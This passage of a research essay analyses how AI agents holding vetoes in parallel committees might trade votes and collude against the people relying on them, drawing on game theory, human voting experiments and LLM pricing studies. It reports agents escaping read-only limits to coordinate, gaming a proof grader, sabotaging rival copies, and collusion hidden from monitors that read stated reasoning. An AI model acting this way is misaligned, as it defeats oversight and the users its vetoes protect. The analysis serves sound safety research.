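Committees with the same rules can also support each other if their proposals vary. In the three-member committee with type A and type B proposals, approving everything under unanimity required a δ of 0.75, because the unluckiest member had to accept a loss of 3. Suppose the same three members run a very large number of these committees at once, each with its own random draw and p still at 0.8. Good and bad draws then largely cancel out within each round.

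A member that defected would veto every proposal that hurts it. It would collect about 1.93 per committee in that round instead of 1, and nothing afterwards. It does better by approving everything if δ is at least 0.48. With a finite number of committees, one member may occasionally lose in nearly all of them, but the members can excuse its vetoes in those rare rounds and give up little by doing so. So parallel committees may be less safe than a single committee with the same rules.

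### What the trade needs

A vetoer gives way in committee B only if it expects a veto there to have consequences. In the example with weights of 3 and 1, let s be the chance that a veto in B ends the trade. The trade then lasts if

δ ≥ 0.4/(0.4 + s).

The threshold is 2/7 when s = 1, 0.44 when s = 0.5 and 0.8 when s = 0.1. If the vetoers cannot recognise each other from one committee to the next, or never learn how the other committee voted, s is close to 0 and the threat disappears.

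Language-model agents often begin a run with no memory of earlier ones, so they would need stored notes, a shared log or messages to carry information between runs. Operators may find these hard to cut off. Clark's *Import AI 472* describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, yet they found a way to use their read access to post on an obscure German wiki. Researchers found 18,000 posts in which the agents asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions.

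Each agent must also care about the other run. Suppose one instance of a model is the Wanter in A and another is the Wanter in B. The instance in B must accept a loss so that the one in A can gain. If it counts results in A at a fraction λ of their full value, it prefers the trade to moderate plans only when λ is above 1/3. At λ = 1/2, the trade needs a δ of 0.62. An instance that cares only about its own committee never concedes, so a designer can prevent the trade by giving each vetoer a stake only in its own committee, provided training instils that aim.

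The Planner also has to propose the extreme plans, and it gains no more from them than from moderate ones. The vetoers could pressure it by rejecting moderate plans in both committees, but each of them would lose 0.4 in every round until the Planner switched to extreme plans.

Linking committees makes mistakes more damaging. Suppose one vote in a thousand is a mistaken veto, and any veto ends cooperation in every committee. With 100 votes per round across all the committees, cooperation would collapse after about ten rounds on average. The agents could forgive some vetoes or punish them only in the committee where they happened, but they would then lose some or all of the extra deterrence that parallel committees provide.

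### What people and firms do

Experiments with people suggest that pooled threats work less well than the theory predicts. Montez and colleagues had 436 participants play the easy and hard games together, either both with one partner or each with a different partner. After three guaranteed rounds, the games continued with a fixed probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, which plays the role of δ. At 0.5, a single partner should have made cooperation possible in the hard game. But cooperation did not differ significantly between the two groups at any of the three probabilities.

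The participants did link the games. With a continuation probability of 0.5, players who had cooperated in both games and then faced a defection in one responded by defecting in both 25 per cent of the time when they had one partner, and 15 per cent when they had two. They also forgave the defection completely more often with one partner than with two, at 30 against 17 per cent. Linking led some pairs to full cooperation and others to full defection, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a second experiment, 128 participants could see the result of the hard game before they chose in the easy one. This should have made contact much more powerful, but contact again had no effect on overall cooperation.

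A follow-up found even less support for the idea that contact helps. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025) paired a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, a game where players mainly need to trust each other to choose the better joint option. Having the same partner in both games could reduce cooperation and coordination, and it lowered payoffs. Many participants punished a defection only in the game where it occurred, which was too weak to prevent defections. Occasional punishment across games disrupted both.

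Evidence from real markets suggests the opposite. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Ciliberto and Williams, 2014) found that US airlines with little contact did not cooperate in setting fares, while those that met in many markets sustained almost perfect coordination. More contact made a difference only when existing contact was low or moderate. Airlines choose their routes, so it is hard to be sure that contact caused the high fares. Unlike students in a laboratory, however, airlines have professional staff and years of shared history, and AI agents with long records and consistent strategies may be more like the airlines.

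### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

A common worry in AI safety is that highly capable systems assigned to check each other would collude against the people who rely on them. Eric Drexler (2025) replies in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can readily prevent this. His argument concerns systems that answer questions, including questions about what plan to adopt. He lists six conditions that affect how hard it is to collude, and the last column of the table applies them to parallel veto committees.

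| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Parallel veto committees that use one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | few | many | few per committee, many overall |
| Effect of a defector | partial collusion is enough | collusion fails unless complete | one veto stops a plan |
| Similarity | shared histories and aims | different histories, opposed aims | same model, perhaps opposed instructions |
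| Communication | free | limited to a few channels | depends on shared logs and memory |
| Decisions | repeated and observable | single and hard to observe | repeated, with votes on record |
| Knowledge of these conditions | shared | not shared | probably shared |

Drexler argues that the conditions that disrupt collusion are practical and often desirable for other reasons. Competing systems propose better answers, and a variety of critics find more errors. When a designer applies fixed models to a series of separate problems, each decision is in effect a single one that ignores history. Drexler therefore expects that a group of individually untrustworthy systems can give trustworthy answers.

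Under a veto rule, a single defector can disrupt collusion, and ignoring history would remove the threat that sustains the two-committee trade. But an operator may well fill every seat with one model and keep a common record because it is cheaper, which recreates several of the conditions that help collusion. Drexler's argument shows that safer designs exist, but not that operators will choose them. General results about what makes collusion between AI agents easier or harder are still scarce, and the Cooperative AI Foundation includes them in the work it would like to fund.

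A deeper objection is that sufficiently intelligent systems will find a way to cooperate if they can all gain from it, perhaps by predicting each other without exchanging messages. In the two-committee example, the objection applies only when the vetoers' stakes differ, because otherwise there is no joint gain.

### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model might not need a threat. In the two-committee example, the Wanter's decision in B mirrors the Unwanter's decision in A. If they decide at the same time in a single round, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both concede and 1.6 if both veto. If only one concedes, it gets 1.2 and the other gets 3.4.

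An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will veto. But suppose the other is a copy, and the agent believes they will choose alike with probability r. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's, it expects 3r + 1.2(1 − r) from conceding and 1.6r + 3.4(1 − r) from vetoing, so conceding is better when r is above 0.61. This trade requires no memory or repetition, so Drexler's single decisions would not prevent it. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

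Some evidence suggests that copies make similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents that started a software project at the same time gave a branch of the code the same name. But similar choices need not be cooperative. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

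Copies of a model also weaken a veto even when they don't intend to collude. Suppose a model wrongly approves some kind of harmful plan 10 per cent of the time. Two vetoers with that error rate would both approve such a plan 1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but 10 per cent if they always agreed. The same error could then recur in every committee that considers such a plan. To guard against these errors, a designer should count two copies as little more than one veto.

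Designers can still limit coordination between copies by keeping them from sharing new information or synchronizing their actions. They can also restart a saved copy offline with a different counterpart and check whether it still concedes. That would help distinguish an agent that concedes because it expects something in return from one that misjudged the plan.

### Agents observed in parallel

The following tests show how agents behave when they share a task, a record or a market. None of the tests involved agents with formal vetoes over each other, or trades between committees.

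In the Anthropic test most like a committee, 45 agents received the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter decided which findings were new and valid. Agents that used the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked independently with about a quarter as much computation. The comparison favors the group, because about half of its findings were in areas the independent agents had not been told to search. Anthropic measured how many flaws the agents found, not whether they traded lenient reviews, so the result is little evidence of whether an arbiter prevents collusion.

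Anthropic observed collusion in a price-setting game with three to eight agents, each seeking its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny using a public list of offers. In a veto committee, a public record of votes might serve the same purpose. The comparison is loose, though, because matching a visible price is much simpler than working out which concessions to exchange.

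In another test, three copies of one model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. They did not know about each other at first, and each could obstruct the others by undoing their work. Copies of every model tested resorted to sabotage, including disabling each other's accounts. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

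Some of those truces served one side better than the others. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. In one of these runs, an agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour its own language. The losing agents then gave up the tasks their users had assigned them. This resembles a veto committee in which one member gets its way by choosing how to settle a dispute. It also shows that agents running the same model can pursue opposed goals vigorously, at least for a time.

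A veto is useful only if its holder acts on what it knows, and Anthropic's agents often failed to. In groups of four, each agent held some facts that the others lacked, and the group needed these facts to see that the option that looked best was the wrong choice. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups decided by majority, so a veto would have let one informed member block the wrong choice, but only if it had recognised how important its information was.

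Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematics agents offers more direct evidence about refusal. Clark reports that 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 problems under instructions that forbade cheating. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every accepted proof in a shared library. After about an hour they had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the method spread through the library and later through messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

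Nine agents exploited the flaw readily, and five more hesitated before joining in. Competition drove some of the cheating, because each problem left the pool once somebody had submitted an accepted proof, so honest work on it was wasted. Another 24 agents refused to cheat and took steps such as warning the others, reporting the flaw or boycotting the task. The other 62 never learned of the flaw. The objectors failed to stop the cheating because nobody monitored the complaints channel and they could not dispute or remove a false proof.

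Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it. A veto would have let them block submissions that did. If three of the 38, chosen at random, had held vetoes over each submission, only about 4 per cent of these panels would have consisted entirely of cheats. This estimate assumes that agents judge other agents' proofs by the standard they apply to their own, and that none of them change their minds under pressure. The second assumption is doubtful over many rounds, since five agents had already switched sides in less than half an hour.

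## What human committees with vetoes do

None of the AI agents in the tests above held formal vetoes over each other. People have held such vetoes in laboratory committees, where they play for small sums and the experimenter sets how much each outcome pays each member. An observer can therefore tell when someone votes against their own interest, which is seldom possible in a real institution. Most participants are students who play for an hour or two, and experimenters usually reshuffle the groups so that nobody can build a reputation.

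### How fast a veto holder's share grows

Nunnari tested his model of a gradual takeover on 96 students at the University of California San Diego. Each committee of three had one veto holder and followed the model's rules. In each round, it divided 60 units, worth at most two dollars. Each member wrote a proposal, and the computer picked one at random for the vote. The computer also drew the first division at random, so veto holders started with about 20 units on average.

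After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued. The probability of continuing, again δ, was 1/2 in four sessions and 3/4 in the other four, so games lasted two and four rounds on average, respectively. The longest ran to 13 rounds.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Units the veto holder gained per round (fitted trend) | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Rounds in which the veto holder had at least two thirds | 43% | 36% |
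| Rounds in which the veto holder and one other member shared most of the budget | 30% | 29% |
| Rounds in which all three had at least a quarter | 15% | 23% |
| Chance that a division of this last kind survived a round | 55% | 80% |
| Chance that a veto holder's two-thirds share survived a round | 97% | 98% |

The veto holder's share rose in both groups, and it was larger in the less patient one, as the model predicts. The categories are broad, since a member who counts as left out may still hold up to 14 units. Nunnari also tried stricter cutoffs, which require 45 units for a dominant share and 18 each for a three-way division. Under these cutoffs, the veto holder and one other member shared most of the budget in 57 per cent of rounds in one group and 50 per cent in the other.

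Veto holders gained more slowly than in the model. By a rough calculation, Nunnari's equilibrium would raise the average veto holder's share from 20 units to about 49 after five rounds with δ = 0.5, and to about 41 with δ = 0.75. The fitted trends reach only about 39 and 33, respectively.

The amount members received for their votes came closer to the prediction. When a veto holder's proposal passed with δ = 0.5, the richer of the other two members lost 20.7 units on average and the poorer one gained 8.0, or 38 per cent of that loss. With δ = 0.75, the loss was 17.0 and the gain 9.3, or 55 per cent. The model predicts 25 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, and somewhat more if the poorer member already holds something. The students had never seen the model, but they demanded more for their votes when the game was likely to last longer, as any agent that looks ahead has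 reason to do.

In the equilibrium with the slide, a division that gives all three members a good share disappears at the first vote, but many such divisions survived in the laboratory. A liking for equal shares could explain some of this, but it would not by itself make patient committees keep these divisions longer. Fear of starting the slide could, because in the model it can preserve some three-way divisions when members are more patient (δ = 0.75) but none when they are less patient (δ = 0.5).

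The second departure is that veto holders did not always accept proposals that left their share unchanged. In the model's slide, the other two members never need to offer the veto holder more than it already has. But when one of their proposals passed, the veto holder gained 6.8 units on average with δ = 0.5 and 3.9 with δ = 0.75. All their proposals together, including those that failed, left its share almost unchanged on average, so veto holders were evidently rejecting the less generous ones. If a proposer took 10 units from the third member and kept them all, the fitted chance that the veto holder agreed was only about 60 per cent. Sympathy for the third member does not explain this, since veto holders were less likely to approve a proposal when that member gained from it.

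This weakens the case for barring veto holders from making proposals, because that safeguard relies on them approving proposals that leave their share unchanged. These veto holders often held out for more, and they gained from other members' proposals as well as their own. Nunnari did not test committees in which the veto holder could not propose, so nobody knows how much veto holders would hold out for in that case.

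According to the article, the same people held the veto throughout a session, but in the printed instructions for the patient sessions, the computer picks a new veto holder for each game. If the role rotated, some members may have tolerated a lopsided division because they expected to hold the veto later.

### What refusals cost, and whom they pay

Other experiments use committees that stop at the first agreement, so there is no later vote in which members could lose what they have won. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, compared such committees with and without a veto holder. Committees with a veto holder took longer to decide and reached less consensus. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had it. The right to propose was also considerably more powerful when combined with a veto.

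Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, describes two versions of an experiment on committees with veto holders. The money to be divided shrank by half when a proposal failed in urgent committees, and by 5 per cent in the others. The design follows the theory of *Voting and vetoing*, which predicts that the shares of members without a veto fall towards zero as delay reduces the money less. Members whose votes the proposer needed usually demanded more than the theory predicts, except for veto holders in the less urgent committees, whose predicted share is already very large. Members without a veto also favoured each other in their proposals and votes, but this did not bring them larger shares. Sung suggests limiting veto holders' right to propose, for example by keeping them from chairing committees.

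In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg found that participants rejected offers more often under unanimity than under majority rule. Because a single refusal was also enough to block an agreement under unanimity, groups lost more to delay. But the divisions were more equal, and every member received something.

Fairness may explain part of this, but unanimity also encourages refusals. A member who turns down an offer under majority rule risks being left out of the next one, while under unanimity the next proposer still needs that member's agreement. A selfish agent would notice this difference too, at least if it was unsure how little the others would accept.

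The value of a refusal also depends on the fallback, which is what each member receives if they fail to agree. Suppose three members can divide 100 units and have fallbacks of 0, 10 and 30. If the first member makes a single final offer under unanimity, it must give the others at least 10 and 30. Under majority rule it needs only one of them to agree, so it gives 10 to the second member and nothing to the third, whose fallback is higher.

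Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, studied a longer game in which the talks may end after any failed round. In equilibrium under unanimity, a member's payoff always rises with its fallback, which is what it receives if the talks end. Their experiment with groups of three confirmed this advantage. Under majority rule, the member with the strongest fallback was more likely to be left out, although its average payoff was not consistently lower.

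This advantage comes from what each member loses in a deadlock, so it doesn't depend on a human sense of fairness. An agent with a veto gains by improving its own fallback, or by making the others believe its fallback is better than it is. A designer who gives every agent a veto should therefore check that all the agents would lose about the same amount in a deadlock.

### Trading votes without binding promises

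The experiments so far concern the division of money. *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules* (Charroin and Vanberg, 2024) studied committees whose members vote on several projects and can trade votes between projects (logrolling). The paper gives this example of what three projects are worth to three members.

| Project | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
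| A | −4 | −4 | +2 |
| B | +5 | −2 | −1 |
| C | −4 | +4 | +3 |

If everyone votes sincerely, nothing passes under unanimity and only project C passes under majority rule. Under unanimity, all three members can agree to pass B and C, which gives them 1, 2 and 2 points respectively. Under majority rule, members 1 and 3 can trade their votes on A and B so that all three projects pass. Compared with sincere voting, each trader gains one point, member 2 loses six, and the group's total falls from 3 to −1.

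Charroin and Vanberg simulated many such committees, with members who make any deal that benefits them. Majority rule gave higher average payoffs when there were few projects. In committees of three, unanimity did better with nine or more projects, because there were more deals to make and no deal could hurt a member who had not agreed to it.

The experiment had 144 participants at Heidelberg University, half under each rule. Groups of three had up to three minutes to vote on three projects. They could chat while voting but could not make binding promises. Each group voted once before the experimenters reshuffled the participants, for 18 rounds in all.

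Vetoes did not stop people from trading. Under unanimity, members voted yes on half of the projects that would hurt them, compared with 34 per cent under majority rule. The comparison is not quite even, because no project in these games had the support of all three members, so under unanimity nothing could pass unless someone voted for a project they didn't support. Nothing passed in 24 per cent of the unanimity rounds.

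Groups rarely made a deal without talking. Only 4 per cent of the deals under unanimity, and 8 per cent under majority rule, came from groups that had not used the chat. Participants often wrote out the exact trade they wanted, many in the first round.

Some participants also broke their promises. In one of the unanimity games, two members could each gain if both approved a project they disliked. Two thirds of the members in the first role and 58 per cent of those in the second did so, but both did so only half the time, so in a quarter of the groups one member approved a disliked project alone. Charroin and Vanberg infer that some participants waited until their partner's vote was final and then changed their own. Others complained in the chat that people had betrayed them.

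A veto offers no protection here, because the cheated member has already given it up. Voting on both projects as one bundle would prevent such cheating but would also let extreme plans through more easily. Any agent that will not meet its partner again has a reason to cheat this way. Surprisingly, many participants kept their word, even though they were strangers who would soon part and had no way to punish a cheat.

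Participants in the experiment also seemed reluctant to harm others. Under majority rule, groups made about 45 per cent of the predicted deals that raised the group's total payoff, but only 22 per cent of those that lowered it. Charroin and Vanberg suggest that concern for others and the difficulty of finding complicated deals limit the damage from vote trading.

But the safest reading is that people made the deals that paid them well. The deals that raised the group's total paid the traders between 15 and 21 points together, while most of the harmful ones paid them 6 to 12. When Charroin and Vanberg's regression includes both the traders' gain and the group's gain, only the traders' gain has a clear effect. The same problem affects their finding that complicated deals are rarer under unanimity. Deals among all three members were less common than deals between two, but they also tended to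 pay less, and the difference is no longer significant once the regression controls for the gains.

Even if the participants did care about others, they were sparing members of their own group, who could complain in the chat. This gives little reason to expect the same restraint towards someone outside the committee who relies on its vetoes.

### Vetoing a package that helps everyone

A member can also use a veto to hold out for a better result in a later vote. In *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) offered committees of three a package of three bills. Each bill was worth 6 points to one member and cost the other two 2 points each, so the whole package gave everyone 2 points. Any member could veto the package anonymously. After a veto, the committee voted on the bills one at a time by majority rule.

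Selfish members should never veto this package, because a veto would leave everyone with nothing instead of 2 points. After a veto, the last bill would fail because it needs the vote of someone who would lose 2 points by it and has no further favour to gain. Nobody would then have a reason to support the second bill, or the first.

Of the experiment's 219 participants at the University of Konstanz, 114 could vote on the package, and the rest voted only on the separate bills. When members could see how the others had voted, they often supported a bill that hurt them, and the member they had helped often returned the favour. Two members could pass their own bills this way and gain 4 points each, while the third lost 4. Many members vetoed the package because they expected to be one of the two who gained.

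Vetoing the package is a poor gamble for the average member. If some pair always forms after a veto, a member needs at least a 75 per cent chance of belonging to it to do better than the 2 points from the package, and a randomly chosen member has a 67 per cent chance. But members knew the order of the bills in advance, and with open votes the earlier bills passed more often. The member whose bill came first therefore had the best reason to use the veto.

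Participants could not communicate and met new partners in each of the 12 periods, so neither promises nor reputation can explain why they returned favours. The most likely reason is a human habit of repaying kindness. An agent that cared only about its own points would accept the first favour and give nothing back. If the others expected this, they would not offer the favour, and nobody would gain by vetoing the package. In a permanent committee, even a selfish agent has a reason to repay favours, so the experiment may understate how often its members would veto a good package.

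With secret ballots, members could not tell whom to reward, so trades became difficult and members blocked the package less often. Hiding individual votes would do much less to prevent vote trading among AI agents under a unanimity rule, because whenever a proposal passes, everyone knows that every member voted yes. Secrecy would hide only who had blocked a proposal, and in a committee of two, a member who voted yes would still know that the other had blocked it.

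In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy also let one member of each committee, the chair, choose the order of the bills. Their experiment used a different group of 120 participants and had no vetoes. Most chairs chose an order that suited themselves, and controlling the order helped them. Members who suffered from the order supported the chair's bill less often, but this was not enough to change the chairs' behaviour. Chairs returned favours more often than other members did, and committees passed more bills than when the computer set the order.

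### Consensus outside the laboratory

Real committees meet for years and decide far more important matters, but nobody sets their members' payoffs. Macé and Treibich give the example of the Council of the European Union, which issues more than 300 legislative acts a year on subjects that matter much more to some countries than to others. They also note that many committees decide by consensus without a formal vote, even where the rules allow a majority to decide.

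Their theory can explain this habit, since patient members may approve proposals they dislike in return for later support. But a majority may also prefer to amend a text rather than outvote a colleague, or a chair may hold a proposal back until nobody objects. The record of agreement looks the same in each case, and it omits both the deals members made beforehand and the proposals that were never introduced because somebody threatened a veto.

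Aksoy (2012), cited by Charroin and Vanberg, looked for such deals in the European Union by comparing the positions that voters expressed before and after negotiations. Voters changed position less often under unanimity than under majority voting. This looks like the opposite of the Heidelberg result, where people voted against their own interest more often under unanimity. The two results may still be compatible, because the projects in the laboratory were fixed and a member could only approve or refuse them, whereas in a real negotiation a member with a secure veto can keep its position and wait for the others to change the text.

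The same review covers studies of the United States Congress by Matter and colleagues (2016 and 2017), who looked for pairs of legislators who repeatedly supported each other's bills. They found that legislators traded support across party lines, and that long relationships in the Senate strengthened this trading. This fits the idea that repeated dealings make trades easier to sustain. But most members of Congress have no veto, so a legislator who refuses to trade can usually be replaced by another, which is not possible under unanimity.

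## Whether learning agents find collusion without being told to

A learning algorithm has to discover vote trading by trial and error, whereas people already understand favours and usually discuss a trade before making it. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from simulated markets, where agents set prices or quantities and none has a veto.

A single member can break either a price agreement or an agreement to approve proposals. A seller can undercut the others and take their customers, and a committee member can stop a proposal with an honest veto. Undercutting benefits the seller immediately, but a veto benefits the member who casts it only if the proposal would have hurt that member. If a harmful proposal benefits every member at an outsider's expense, no member has an incentive to veto it. A veto blocks the proposal entirely, whereas some customers may keep paying high prices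 after one seller undercuts the rest.

The two settings also give learners different feedback. A seller that raises its price alone loses customers, whereas a member that votes yes alone loses nothing because the others' vetoes block the proposal. But the member also doesn't learn what would have happened if the proposal had passed.

### How Q-learning sellers reach high prices

Q-learning is a simple method of learning by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation it can recognise. In a well-known simulation by Calvano et al. (2020), the situation was the set of prices that the sellers had charged in the previous round. A seller that charges a price in situation s, earns a profit π and ends up in situation s′ changes the score of that price to

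(1 − α) × old score + α × (π + δ × best score in s′),

where α sets the speed of learning. The seller usually charges the price with the highest score and sometimes tries a random one, but less and less often as time passes. As Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, recount, these sellers systematically learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

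This result requires memory of past prices. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, notes that sellers without it cannot sustain collusion once experimentation dies out. If a seller's table does not record past prices, it assigns the same future value after a price cut as after a high price, so the cut gets the better score.

The same reasoning applies to votes. Suppose two members decide by unanimity, and each proposal gives 3 to one of them, chosen at random, and takes 1 from the other. Approving everything would give each an average of 1 per round, compared with 0 from sincere voting. If a member's table lists only the current proposal, a member that would lose 1 expects the same future payoffs whether it votes yes or no, so it vetoes. It can learn to trade votes only if the table also records how the other member voted before. There may be exceptions, since Compte cites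 work by Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) in which agents that never stop experimenting cooperate even without memory.

Learners are less likely to discover vote trading by accident than they are to discover high prices. Two sellers who happen to try a high price in the same round both profit immediately, whereas two members who approve a type B proposal, which gives the third member 5 and costs them 1 each, both lose at first, and any reward comes later. They also have to experiment at the same time. If each tries a yes vote on such proposals 5 per cent of the time, both do so on only one proposal in 400. Compte finds that even in pricing games and prisoner's dilemmas, Q-learners can get stuck in long phases without cooperation, because they have to experiment simultaneously to leave them. Random shocks that affect each agent's payoff separately make leaving even harder.

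Other simple learners also collude. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues) proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learners that train against themselves learn to cooperate. They do so by learning to repeat an action after a good result and switch after a bad one. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues) finds that two traders reach collusive prices when each only adjusts its behaviour in whatever direction increases its own wealth.

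### When a trained seller meets a new rival

A Q-learner's strategy may work only against the rival it trained with. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of Q-learning sellers until each seller's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, or until they reached a limit of a billion rounds. They then matched a trained seller with a language model for 20 runs of 1,000 rounds each. Prices did not settle in any run. The language model tried to hold its price steady and encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices.

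After 1,000 rounds, the lower of the two prices averaged 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8 per cent above if it was still learning. The 8 per cent markup is about as high as in some pairs of language models whose prices did settle, so customers may pay too much even when no stable agreement forms.

The new rival was also a different kind of agent, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether unfamiliarity or the difference in method caused the breakdown. Pairing two Q-learners that had trained with different partners would be a cleaner test. The result is still some reason to mix types of agent on a veto committee or replace members occasionally, although pairs of language models may adapt to a replacement much faster.

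### Language models that set prices

Language models need far less time because their training has already given them some information about markets. The main agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each agent was given its own prices, sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and usually its rivals' prices too, but not the formula for demand. The instructions set a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. Prices counted as settled when they stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row.

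With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47. At that price, neither seller gains by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about $1.92. The table gives averages over ten runs. Where prices never settled, it shows the lowest price in the last round.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Price | Competitive price | Price above competitive level |
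|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 159 | $1.47 | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's prices | 151 | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 458 | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
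| Five patient | never | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The last three rows differ from the published percentages of 36, 11 and 3 because Keppo and colleagues compare every group with the price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the figures here use a price recalculated for each number of sellers from the same demand formula. Collusion still weakens with four and five sellers, but much less than in the published figures. The three-seller groups reached the full monopoly price for three sellers, which is exactly $2.00, but they may have chosen it because it is a round number.

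Unequal patience weakened collusion without ending it. In theory, a short-sighted seller with a discount factor of 0 should undercut any agreement and bring the price down to $1.47. But in a typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. By the demand formula, these prices give the patient seller about 18 per cent more profit than competition would, and the short-sighted one about 34 per cent more. The patient seller kept to an unequal arrangement rather than start a price war, much as a patient veto holder might accept a poor deal to avoid deadlock.

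The theory also fails to explain why missing data mattered so much. If one price cut would bring competitive prices forever, a discount factor of only about 0.39 is enough to sustain the monopoly price. At 0.95, collusion should survive even if a rival notices just one price cut in thirty. But in one run, the seller without data kept its price at about $1.60 and didn't follow when its rival tried to lead prices up, so the rival undercut it at $1.55. The two never reached an agreement that the threat of competitive prices could have protected.

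A difference in model size hardly lowered the price. The larger model set a stable price and the smaller one learned to follow it, although this took more than twice as long. A designer who puts a large and a small version of the same model on a committee should therefore not expect the size difference alone to prevent collusion.

With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers settled at $2.31, 57 per cent above the competitive price. That is well above the monopoly price, and by the demand formula they earned only about 7 per cent more than competing sellers would. When the sellers were unequally patient, the price fell to $2.00, but collusion probably became more profitable, because two sellers charging that price would earn close to the monopoly profit. Each result comes from only five runs.

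### Written bans and stated reasons

An instruction not to collude had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5-mini sellers told not to collude cut their prices to about $1.04, barely above their cost of $1, except where one of them lacked price data. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices rose when a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters received a similar instruction. In that experiment, two sellers started near the competitive price and played 300 rounds, in 20 runs per condition. The profit gain in the next table is 0 if sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit.

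| Condition | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| The same, with an instruction to collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| The same, with notice that behaviour and thoughts will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 |
| The same, with an instruction to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with fines set by a "warden" model | $1.64 | 0.39 |
| Direct change to the model's internal activity | $1.49 | 0.01 |

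The ban lowered the profit gain only because the sellers set prices so badly that both they and their customers were worse off. Adding a definition of a cartel raised the average price to $2.07. Riemer and colleagues report that such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so a small model may fail to infer how to avoid collusion. The effect of the monitoring notice is uncertain because the margins of error overlap with those of the plain instruction.

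Riemer and colleagues compared the model's internal states at the moments in earlier runs that had most increased later profits with its states at the moments that had most reduced them. They then added the difference to the model's internal activity while it reasoned. This brought prices close to the competitive level when applied in one direction and raised the profit gain to 0.78 when applied in the other.

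The sellers' written reasoning did not reveal the change. A language model that read it estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent whether the sellers competed or colluded, and a panel of seven models did no better. This shows that a model's stated reasons can fail to reflect its behaviour when someone alters its internals, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens in an unaltered model. An overseer of a veto committee should still not rely only on members' stated reasons for voting yes. Riemer and colleagues propose certifying agents by their behaviour in representative situations instead.

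### What enforced sanctions change

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban on collusion with enforced sanctions in Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms run by language models sold several products over many rounds. They could collude by dividing the products between them, so that each firm mainly supplied its own share and faced little competition.

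Their measure of collusion combines two signs of such a division. One is how unevenly each firm spreads its output across the products. The other is how concentrated each product's supply is, calculated as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. This sum is 0.5 if two firms share a market equally and 1 if one firm has it all. They use the two signs to place each run in a tier, with higher tiers for stronger collusion.

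One group of firms had no governance, a second received a written ban on collusion, and a third operated under a public list of rules, sanctions and ways to regain good standing. In the third group, one program searched market results for evidence of collusion and another applied the listed sanctions. Neither rewrote the firms' decisions. Each group had 90 runs across six combinations of models, three with the same model in both firms and three with different models.

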